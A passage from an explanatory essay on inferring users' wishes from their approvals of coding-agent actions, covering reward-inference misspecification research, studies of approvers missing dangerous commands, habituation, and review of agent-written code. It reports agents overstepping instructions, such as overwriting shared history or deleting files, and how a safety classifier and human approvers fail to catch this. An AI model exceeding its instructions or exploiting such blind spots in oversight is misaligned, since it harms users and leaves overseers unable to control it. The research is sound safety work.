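The proof is that, given any explanation, a small program can work out the behaviour, and another can turn that behaviour into each of these three explanations. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation available. Flipping the sign of both the wants and the planner also turns any sensible explanation into an equally simple one with opposite wants.

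Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They give informal arguments for this claim and leave it as a conjecture. Their proof about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short.

Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which observation alone cannot supply. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, a developer might assume that uploading passwords has a value of −5 to every user. If a user allows 80% of such uploads, then under the formula above that user reads about 20% of prompts. The developer can then use this one assumption to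 correct the inferred values of all other requests, as long as the user reads every kind of request equally often. Audit labels provide assumptions of this sort on a larger scale.

### Worse than learning nothing

Using the wrong feedback model can be worse than ignoring the approver. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, because what real people truly want is unknown. They altered one part at a time of the standard method for computing the best course of action, which made some simulated people short-sighted, others too optimistic, and others prone to overestimate their control over chance events. A learner then watched each person act in small artificial environments and assigned a probability to each possible reward function. When the learner assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational, it often gave the true reward function a lower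 probability than before it saw any behaviour.

In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The learner assumes that the person weighed both, and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more. Similarly, if an approver thinks only about what a command does today, a learner may conclude that the approver doesn't care about the damage it does next week.

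The familiarity example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the learner knows that a familiar command (f = 1) has a value of either 1 or −1 and initially considers both equally likely. The command is harmful, but the approver allows it in 19 of 20 prompts, which is typical for a habit strength of b = 4. The learner's conclusion depends on the habit strength it assumes.

| Habit strength the learner assumes | Probability it gives to "harmful" |
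|---|---|
| b = 0 (the usual model) | about 1 in 66 million |
| b = 3 | 46% |
| b = 4 (correct) | 76% |
| b = 5 | 84% |

With the usual model, the learner goes from even odds to near certainty of the wrong answer. A learner that assumes the right kind of bias but the wrong strength does far better. Chan and colleagues found the same in many of their simulations, where assuming the right type of bias beat the Boltzmann assumption even when the assumed strength was wrong. But with b = 3 the learner still underestimates the habit, and after thousands of prompts it too would become sure that the command is useful.

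Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one to a learner with the correct model. A perfectly rational approver allows every action with a positive value, so the record shows only the sign of u. A noisy approver allows a valuable action more often than a marginal one, so the approval rate also shows how much the action matters. If an approver with a habit of b = 4 denies most requests for a fully familiar command, the command's value must be below −4. But a learner can use this information only if it knows the bias accurately.

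### Options the approver never considered

A feedback model also includes an assumption about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

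Similarly, an approver who clicks "allow" without reading does not consider denying. If "allow" is the only option in the general formula, its probability is 1 whatever the user wants, so the click provides no information about u. A learner that assumes the user weighed "allow" against "deny" counts the same click as evidence that the action is good.

The learner can also assume that the user had options that the prompt did not offer. Suppose a user wants a database command to run on a test copy, but can only allow it on the live database or deny it and lose an hour's work. The user allows it. If the learner assumes that the user could have edited the command, it will infer that the user doesn't mind which database the agent changes.

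Freedman and colleagues measured how much harm such errors do by simulating people and robots on four small grids, with 24 randomly generated cases for each type of error. The results varied widely. When the person's best option was in both the set the person considered and the set the robot considered, the error often made no difference on average. The researchers prove that gains and losses cancel exactly if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pairing of sets is as likely as the same pairing with the sets swapped.

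The worst losses came when the person's choice was the worst of the options that the robot assumed were available. The robot then inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. In the type of error that allowed this, the average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar types. These averages depend on how the researchers generated the cases, so they are weak evidence of how often the worst case arises in practice. But it can easily arise with a permission prompt, which has only two answers. A user who allows a harmful command without considering a denial has chosen the worse of the two options that the learner assumes they had.

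### How much a small misspecification matters

No model of human feedback will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a learner with a nearly correct model will infer approximately what people want. The main results come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and they seem at first to disagree.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result concerns people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person strongly overvalues a tiny interval around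 each recorded action. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but every action in the data falls inside one. The construction does not carry over directly to approvals, because an approver chooses between only two answers and so has no such intervals to overvalue.

The optimistic result is a bound. Let θ* be the numbers that describe what the person really wants and θ̃ the learner's estimate. Then, on average over possible datasets,

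‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's choices diverge from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations that the person meets. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of wants best fits the data under the true model of the person. They also assume "strong log-concavity", which means that as the learner varies its guess about the person's wants, the log-probability of each choice curves downwards everywhere by at least c.

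In the familiarity example, the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. For a single kind of request with approval rate P, the curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the approver allows half of the requests but only 0.045 when the approver allows 95%. For the harmful familiar command, D is 1.08 and the bound on the squared error is about 48. The actual squared error is 16, since the learner infers 3 instead of −1. The bound is loose because a habit of b = 4 is not a small misspecification, and near-unanimous approval loosens it further.

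The curvature assumption is also hard to satisfy when the learner must infer many wants, because Hong and colleagues require every choice to be informative about each want. But a user's decision about whether to let the AI run a test suite may reveal nothing about how they feel about overwriting shared history. If the AI rarely asks to overwrite shared history, thousands of routine approvals will not correct a mistaken estimate of how the user feels about it.

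Their experiments avoided this difficulty by inferring only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They used both simulated biases and recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards these people's actual play, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the position.

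Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which misspecifications are harmless given unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best action in every situation if, and essentially only if, the person chooses that action more often than any other. For approvals, this means the approver must be right more than half the time about each kind of request, the same condition as in the previous section. The familiarity-driven approver fails this condition wherever b·f has the opposite sign to u and a larger magnitude.

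Ranking all possible courses of action correctly is much harder than finding the best one. The only misspecification that Skalse and Abate find harmless for ranking is a wrong value of β. For example, Approver A from the previous section answers 10% of all requests wrongly, so the learner infers a value of 2.2 for every safe request and −2.2 for every dangerous one. It therefore makes the right decisions, but it treats deleting one file by mistake as no better than wiping a company's database.

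In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then allow the inferred reward to be slightly wrong and measure how wrong it is. Their measure is 0 if the inferred and true rewards rank all courses of action identically and 1 if the rankings are opposite. They prove that for the Boltzmann model and any other continuous model, an arbitrarily small misspecification can almost completely reverse the ranking.

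The simplest case involves values close to zero. An approver allows 50.25% of requests with u = 0.01 and 49.75% of those with u = −0.01, so a learner whose model is off by half a percentage point can confuse the two. Excluding small values does not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and do not affect the ranking.

A slight error about how much the person discounts the future can do similar damage. Suppose a plan has two steps, and compared with a second reward function, the first gives 990 more for step one and 1,000 less for step two. For a person who values the next step at 0.99 of the present one, both functions give the plan the same value, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. For someone who values it at 0.98, the plan is worth 10 more under the first function. Larger numbers can make this gap arbitrarily wide, so a learner that assumes the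 wrong discount can get the ranking badly wrong. This matters for approvals when the user is weighing an immediate benefit against a later drawback, as with a quick fix that someone will have to undo.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that covers every possible set of wants, so a single contrived counterexample would defeat it. They acknowledge that most cases might still turn out well, and that restricting the wants considered could rule out some counterexamples. Hong and colleagues make assumptions that rule out many awkward cases, then average over datasets.

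The two pairs of researchers also measure error differently. If the true value is −0.01 and the learner infers 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the preference is reversed. This reversal does little harm if the user really is almost indifferent, but it can do a lot of harm if u looks small only because the approver barely reacts to a serious danger.

Developers usually benefit from a more accurate feedback model, but a model that fits well on average can still be wrong about a particular kind of request. A strong, ordinary habit is enough to produce the errors in the familiarity example.

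### When auto mode reads too much into consent

Claude Code's auto mode shows a related failure in a deployed product. Its classifier follows written instructions, but it still has to infer what a user wants from what the user has said and allowed. Anthropic tested an early version, running on its Sonnet 4.6 model, on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. The classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

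In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as overwrite shared history or delete something, but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In some cases the user had made a broad request, such as "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), which does not mention overwriting history. In others the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls such requests and earlier approvals "approval-shaped evidence".

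If a user asks for a clean-up and doesn't forbid overwriting history, the agent would be wrong to take that as permission, because the user may never have thought of the possibility. This mistake is similar to the robot's mistake about the peanuts.

Closer analysis did not prevent these errors. The quick filter on its own missed 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. Adding the slower reasoning stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

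Anthropic also tested a version that received only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

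## How people err when they approve agent actions

Approver B, who trusts whatever looks familiar, is hypothetical, and real people may not resemble B. There is fairly good evidence that people approve dangerous actions that arrive among routine ones, but much weaker evidence that they deny safe but unfamiliar actions.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the largest experiment on agent approvals in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

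The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

The testers' errors were therefore systematic, but the long run of prompts explains only part of them. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If fast, careless testers got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who saw the command late.

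The testers noticed some of the dangerous commands. They stopped 143, whereas they would have stopped about 32 if they had refused only 3%, the rate at which Claude Code's ordinary users refuse prompts. By the fiftieth prompt, though, they were refusing dangerous commands at close to that rate.

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

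| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses were unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused 6, so both missed the other 110. If every session counts as a separate trial, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred such experiments. That assumption may be too generous, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few that were hard for both people and auto mode could account for the whole gap.

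Because people and the classifier miss many of the same commands, asking a tester about every command that auto mode allowed would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The overlap also inflates catch rates measured only on commands that people refused. Auto mode blocked 137 of those 143 commands, so a developer who knew only about them would estimate its catch rate at 96% instead of 89%.

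The testers in the experiment worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But people at work have deadlines, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, so they may instead have been more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product at a time when it wanted users to switch to it. The dangerous commands were obvious, so the results provide little evidence about subtle dangers. The experiment also did not measure how often people or auto mode stopped safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably did not earn its score that way, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

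Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 on Anthropic's severity scale, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment but would not be enough on its own, because the figures cover only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode. People who approve by hand may have been doing riskier work.

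### Why a 97% approval rate does not show error

Anthropic suggests that users who approve 97% of permission prompts are often clicking through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate cannot tell these explanations apart. Let π be the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are in fact dangerous, and let a and d again be the rates of false approval and false denial. Then

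approval rate = (1 − π)(1 − d) + πa.

One equation with three unknowns has many solutions. Here are three approvers who each see 1,000 requests and approve 970.

| Approver | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads nothing and denies 3% at random | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Misses dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers | 10 | 9 | 29 |

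Telling these approvers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. This helps a little because it shows they are willing to refuse an agent, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

The 97% also excludes many decisions that users have stopped making. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a Bash command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The remaining prompts go to users who have kept the checks on, for commands they have not yet saved a rule for. A user's approval rate can therefore change with their settings, even if they judge requests as well as before.

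### What developers approve without looking closely

Surveys can show where developers pay least attention, though they cannot count errors. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% did so often for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The other types included running destructive commands and changing the settings of live systems.

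To leak a password, an agent has to read it and then send it somewhere. It makes sense to look hardest at requests to read secrets, but sending falls under the type of action that developers check least.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but with about 100 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a moderate real difference. Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing code differs from approving actions. A code reviewer has finished code to examine and can return to it, while someone approving an action has to predict what it will do, usually in the middle of another task, and its effects may never appear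 in the code.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Perhaps a diff gives them something concrete to check, or perhaps these developers are more careful in general. The evidence linking review habits to care is weak, since only six of the 76 combinations of habit and action type tested showed a reliable link. In one of those six, developers who consulted documentation were less careful about requests to read secrets.

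Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also, for six of the seven types of action, reported approving without close review more often than the others.

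A company cannot assume it will get reliable labels by choosing approvers who know the dangers or review code well. But this evidence doesn't show that learning about risks makes people careless. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, because it can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. Their findings also depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. Still, only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, which means many would have had trouble finding out later that they had approved something harmful.

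### What an approval can mean

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what they do when an approval prompt appears. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they skimmed them. About a third said they checked which file the request named, a quarter looked at the command or title, and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers. Someone who looks only at the file name will tend to miss dangers elsewhere in the command, so their mistakes are predictable.

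A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. An interviewee who had at first worried about permissions described seeing similar requests again and again: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". A third interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

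Based on these accounts, the researchers advise against reading repeated approvals as preferences. The accounts also show that deadlines, which approval logs rarely record, affect how people decide.

People are also poor judges of their own attention. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. These were different groups, so the figures do not directly contradict each other, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap within one group. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't, while remaining highly confident. They were judging finished code, not permission prompts, but a harmful command can also run without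 any sign of failure.

### Commands that hide their effects

Reading an approval prompt closely does not help if the prompt omits the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 80 of the reports, a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 it was that the approval prompt gave too little information.

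Like `npm test`, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever instructions are in a file. The command `cargo build`, which compiles Rust programs, can also run a script that came with somebody else's code. If the script is malicious, it can read the user's key for logging in to servers, while the approval prompt shows only an ordinary build command.

Long commands can be as hard to judge as short ones. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, the approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent is able to change.

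The 290 reports are not a random sample, so they do not show what share of false approvals come from uninformative prompts. Harm that nobody notices usually goes unreported. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the affected user never found out about the harm, and a security researcher reported it.

Automated approvers make the same mistake, which suggests that inattention is not the only cause. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested five approval systems that judge requests from text. On a benchmark called SABER, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with these systems, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. A sixth system, which also received a report of what each command did, reduced this to 6.7%. In one task, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script already in the project. The script read a file of secrets and tried to send it out, but neither the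 user's request nor the command gave any sign of this.

Approving that script is a false approval, even though the danger could not have been found by reading the prompt more carefully. Such errors occur mainly with commands that run other files, many of which are very familiar to developers. People and text-based classifiers will tend to make these errors on the same commands. This might explain some of the overlap in Anthropic's experiment, although Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, so few of them can have had dangers as well hidden as this script's.

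### Habits that spread between prompts

Security researchers studied inattention to warnings long before coding agents existed. They call the decline in attention after many similar prompts *habituation*. A review of the field, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021), describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after only three exposures.

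*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) used functional MRI to show that the brain responds less to security warnings when they are repeated, an effect called "repetition suppression". Brain scans alone do not show that people make worse decisions, but *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found in a field experiment that people heeded permission warnings substantially less over three weeks. The decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, so the repeated look of a warning seems to be part of the cause.

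The habit can also spread to a prompt the person has never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people saw frequent notifications unrelated to security, followed by a single security warning. Participants paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often, and the effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notifications in look and feel. The paper concludes that people were generalizing a habit from one kind of message to another, and were not merely tired.

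Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) followed this up with two field experiments and another brain-imaging study in an article also called *The Fog of Warnings*. They argue that the spread is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can tell a security warning from an ordinary notification when they think about it. If so, teaching approvers to recognise dangerous requests will not be enough, because the habit takes effect before they apply what they know.

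A coding agent tends to show every command in the same kind of box with the same buttons, so the habit of approving harmless commands can easily spread to dangerous ones. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has a strong habit by the time the first dangerous one appears. Anthropic's experiment reproduced this situation by replacing an ordinary command with a dangerous one.

Habituation could explain why the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but so could tiredness, and the experiment did not separate the two. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because rest should cure tiredness but might not stop a habit triggered by the look of a prompt from returning when a similar prompt appears. In code review, where people judge finished work, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates also rose as reviewers gained experience with agents.

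### Phone permissions and everyday assistants

The studies so far measure one kind of mistake or none, but research on phone permissions has measured both kinds in the same people. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to decide on requests from 14 popular Android apps. For 12 of the requests, the researchers could determine the right answer in advance. Six were essential to something the user had just tried to do, such as a request for camera access when the user wanted to take a picture. The other six were unnecessary, because they brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with what the user or the app was doing.

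Participants denied 8% of the essential requests and allowed 45% of the unnecessary ones. The majority was right about all six essential requests but only four of the six unnecessary ones. A policy trained to copy the majority would therefore grant two requests that it should refuse. Each situation drew at least 90 decisions, so the majority's two errors are unlikely to be due to too few answers.

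Groschupp and colleagues suggest that people trusted the requests because they came from reputable apps. If so, these participants fit the familiarity-driven approver well, but the study included no obscure apps for comparison, so the explanation remains untested. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody's data was at stake.

The researchers then let an AI model make some of the same decisions, showed participants its answers and reasons, and asked whether they agreed. Participants sided with the model 60% of the time when they had allowed a request it would have denied, but only 27% of the time when they had denied a request it would have allowed. Some participants may have given in to a persuasive explanation, but they were more willing to take back an approval than a denial, which suggests that more of their approvals were mistakes by their own standards.

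Requests from AI agents show a similar imbalance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Under one of the three permission designs compared, 34 participants decided whether to allow each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants approved these 40% of the time. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post saying the user was travelling to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

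Going beyond the task is not always harmful, and a fully informed user might be glad of the call to the airport. Yan has better evidence of error from participants who used another design. Before the simulated day began, some of them said the assistant should never take certain actions. When it later asked to take those actions, they approved 24 of 56 requests. Perhaps some changed their minds once they saw the details, but a policy fitted to their approvals would learn the opposite of what they had said they wanted.

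### Do people deny what is safe but strange?

Two of these studies give a rate for false denials. The phone users denied 8% of essential requests. In Yan's study, the participants who decided on every action denied about 6% of the actions that the task required (22 of 374). Some of those denials may have been preferences rather than errors.

Neither figure is good evidence of how people handle unfamiliar requests. The phone users had just tried to do something that needed the permission, and Yan's participants saw each action described in plain language. A developer seeing `lsof -i :3000` for the first time has much less information to judge it by. False denials are probably more common in such cases, but neither study compared familiar requests with unfamiliar ones.

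Salerno and colleagues offer indirect evidence. In their survey, 64% of practitioners said they checked unexpected requests more carefully, and some of the people they interviewed were wary of unfamiliar commands. But people who check more carefully don't necessarily deny more requests. Someone who looks up `lsof` will learn that it is harmless here and allow it, so extra scrutiny could even reduce false denials.

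In the same survey, 56% said they would never give an agent root or `sudo` access, which allows it to change anything on the computer, and 23% said they would never let it delete files. Anyone who follows such a rule will sometimes refuse a safe and useful action. But some of these refusals are preferences rather than errors. One interviewee, for example, would rather delete files personally.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports that about 85% of participants either allowed every data request or denied every one for entertainment and smart-home tasks, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Those who denied every request must have turned down some harmless ones, but the study did not measure whether those denials were mistakes.

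The evidence for this half of approver B's behaviour is therefore weak. None of these studies tested it directly by showing people safe commands that differed only in how familiar they looked and comparing how often people denied them.

Claude Code users deny only 3% of requests, which limits how common denials of safe but unfamiliar requests can be. B denies 655 of the 10,000 requests in the invented mix, or 6.6%, more than twice that rate. If Claude Code users saw the same mix and all their denials fell on safe but unfamiliar requests, they would deny only 35% of those requests. A policy that copied the majority of all users would therefore learn to allow them. But the 3% is an average, and a policy fitted to one unusually suspicious user could still learn to deny everything that user finds strange.

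## What code review shows about patterned approval

Researchers have studied code review for much longer than permission prompts, using both project records and controlled experiments. Most of this work concerns pull requests, in which a developer proposes a set of changes to a project's code. Another developer reads the changed lines, comments on some of them, and approves the changes, asks for revisions or gives no verdict. The author can revise the code and request another review. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the changes into the project.

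Code reviewers work under easier conditions than people answering permission prompts. They can spend an hour examining finished code, run tests or question the author. Their team can also often undo a bad merge before the code reaches users, whereas an approved command runs immediately. Errors that persist in code review may well affect permission prompts too, though perhaps to a different extent.

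### Approvals rise with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* tracked how individual reviewers treated agents' work over time. It covers 11,429 reviews written on public GitHub projects between January and July 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

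The change looks larger when the reviews are split into tenths by reviewer experience. The third and fourth rows below follow from the first two.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Approvals among reviews with a verdict | 71% | 88% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

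Most of the reviews that were not approvals were comments without a verdict, an option that a permission prompt does not offer. The 28% approval rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers were stricter than Claude Code users, who approved 97% of permission prompts. More than half of the rise in approvals came from a fall in comments without a verdict, and the rest from a fall in requests for revisions.

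### Better agents or less careful reviewers?

At least four explanations could account for the rise:

- The agents wrote better code.
- Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound.
- Reviewers had too much work and approved pull requests to get through them.
- Reviewers became habituated and stopped looking closely.

The agents may well have improved, since their makers updated them during those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to check this. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but a change can be better written without being shorter. Approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against steady improvement in the agents. However, reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate.

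The evidence on workload is mixed. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is probably waiting rather than reading, so the increase could reflect a growing backlog. But pull requests that waited longer were not reliably more likely to be approved.

The paper favours habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rates stayed steady wrote about as many as before. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before.

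The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests in 31% of reviews and people's in 38%. By June the rate for people had fallen to 29%, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher.

If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen. A heavy workload should also have affected both, unless reviewers rushed only the agents' pull requests. But better agents, justified trust and habituation to agents' work would each raise approvals for agents alone, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. It also doesn't follow the same reviewers across both kinds of pull request, because too few had reviewed enough of each. And if developers gave agents more of the easy tasks and kept the hard ones, the two rates could have diverged without any change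 in how people reviewed.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) returned to the subject in September in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They report a similar rise, but they used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so it is not an independent replication. They describe the approval rate for human-written pull requests as having no clear direction, while the June paper calls it a decline. Either description is evidence against the explanation that reviewers became more lenient in general.

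The study's new question was whether comments became less informative as reviewers gained experience. Its four measures, applied to 10,104 comments, were variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked a question or proposed an action. None showed a reliable decline. For example, 73% of comments in the first tenth contained a question, a proposed action or a piece of code, compared with 71% in the last. The average length also stayed at about 17.5 words.

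Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but the comments were no less substantive. This could be because the agents' code had fewer faults. It could also be because reviewers approved some pull requests without reading them and reviewed the rest properly, like the approver in the earlier example who reads only some prompts.

Yu and colleagues did find a change when they converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. But the mix of topics also changed, so reviewers may just have been commenting on different code.

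The two papers together show that reviewers became more willing to approve agents' work, but not that they made more mistakes. To tell whether they did, researchers would need to know how many faults the code contained and how many the reviewers caught.

### Faults that reviewers are not looking for

Controlled experiments can provide those numbers because the researchers plant the faults themselves. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants, mostly software engineers, review a code change with two security flaws. One exposed sensitive information in an error message. The other was the use of MD5 to protect passwords, even though MD5 is outdated and attackers can break it quickly.

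Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, one found the error message flaw (3%) and seven found the password flaw (21%). Of another 41 who were asked to focus on security, 46% found the error message flaw and 61% found the password flaw. Two more groups were also given a security checklist, which for one group was tailored to the flaws in the code. Neither group did reliably better than the one with instructions alone.

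With the instruction, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times as high, counting both flaws and all the groups that received it. Braz and colleagues describe the instruction as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Participants who hadn't been told to look for security flaws often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and three said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility. Lack of knowledge may be one reason many participants still missed the flaws after being told to look, since an instruction can redirect attention without teaching reviewers what is unsafe.

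A colleague's comment can direct attention in a similar way. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, gave 85 developers code with three planted bugs, two of the same type. Some developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of those two, and the researchers measured whether they found the other.

The comment made a large difference for one type of bug, a failure to check whether a value passed to the code was missing. Reviewers usually assume that such checks happen elsewhere. Of the 21 participants who saw the comment, 13 found this bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. The odds of finding the bug were about 12 times higher with the comment, but with so few people this estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 68.

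Comments about a bug that reviewers normally look for had no detectable effect. Spadini and colleagues also expected comments to distract reviewers from other types of bug, but found no reliable evidence that they did. In the group where the comment helped, 67% found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% of those who saw no comment. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real distraction effect.

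These results complicate the earlier advice to hide colleagues' answers from approvers. Independent approvers will all miss a danger that none of them thinks to look for, but if one person does notice it, their comment could alert the others.

### Faults at the end of a long change

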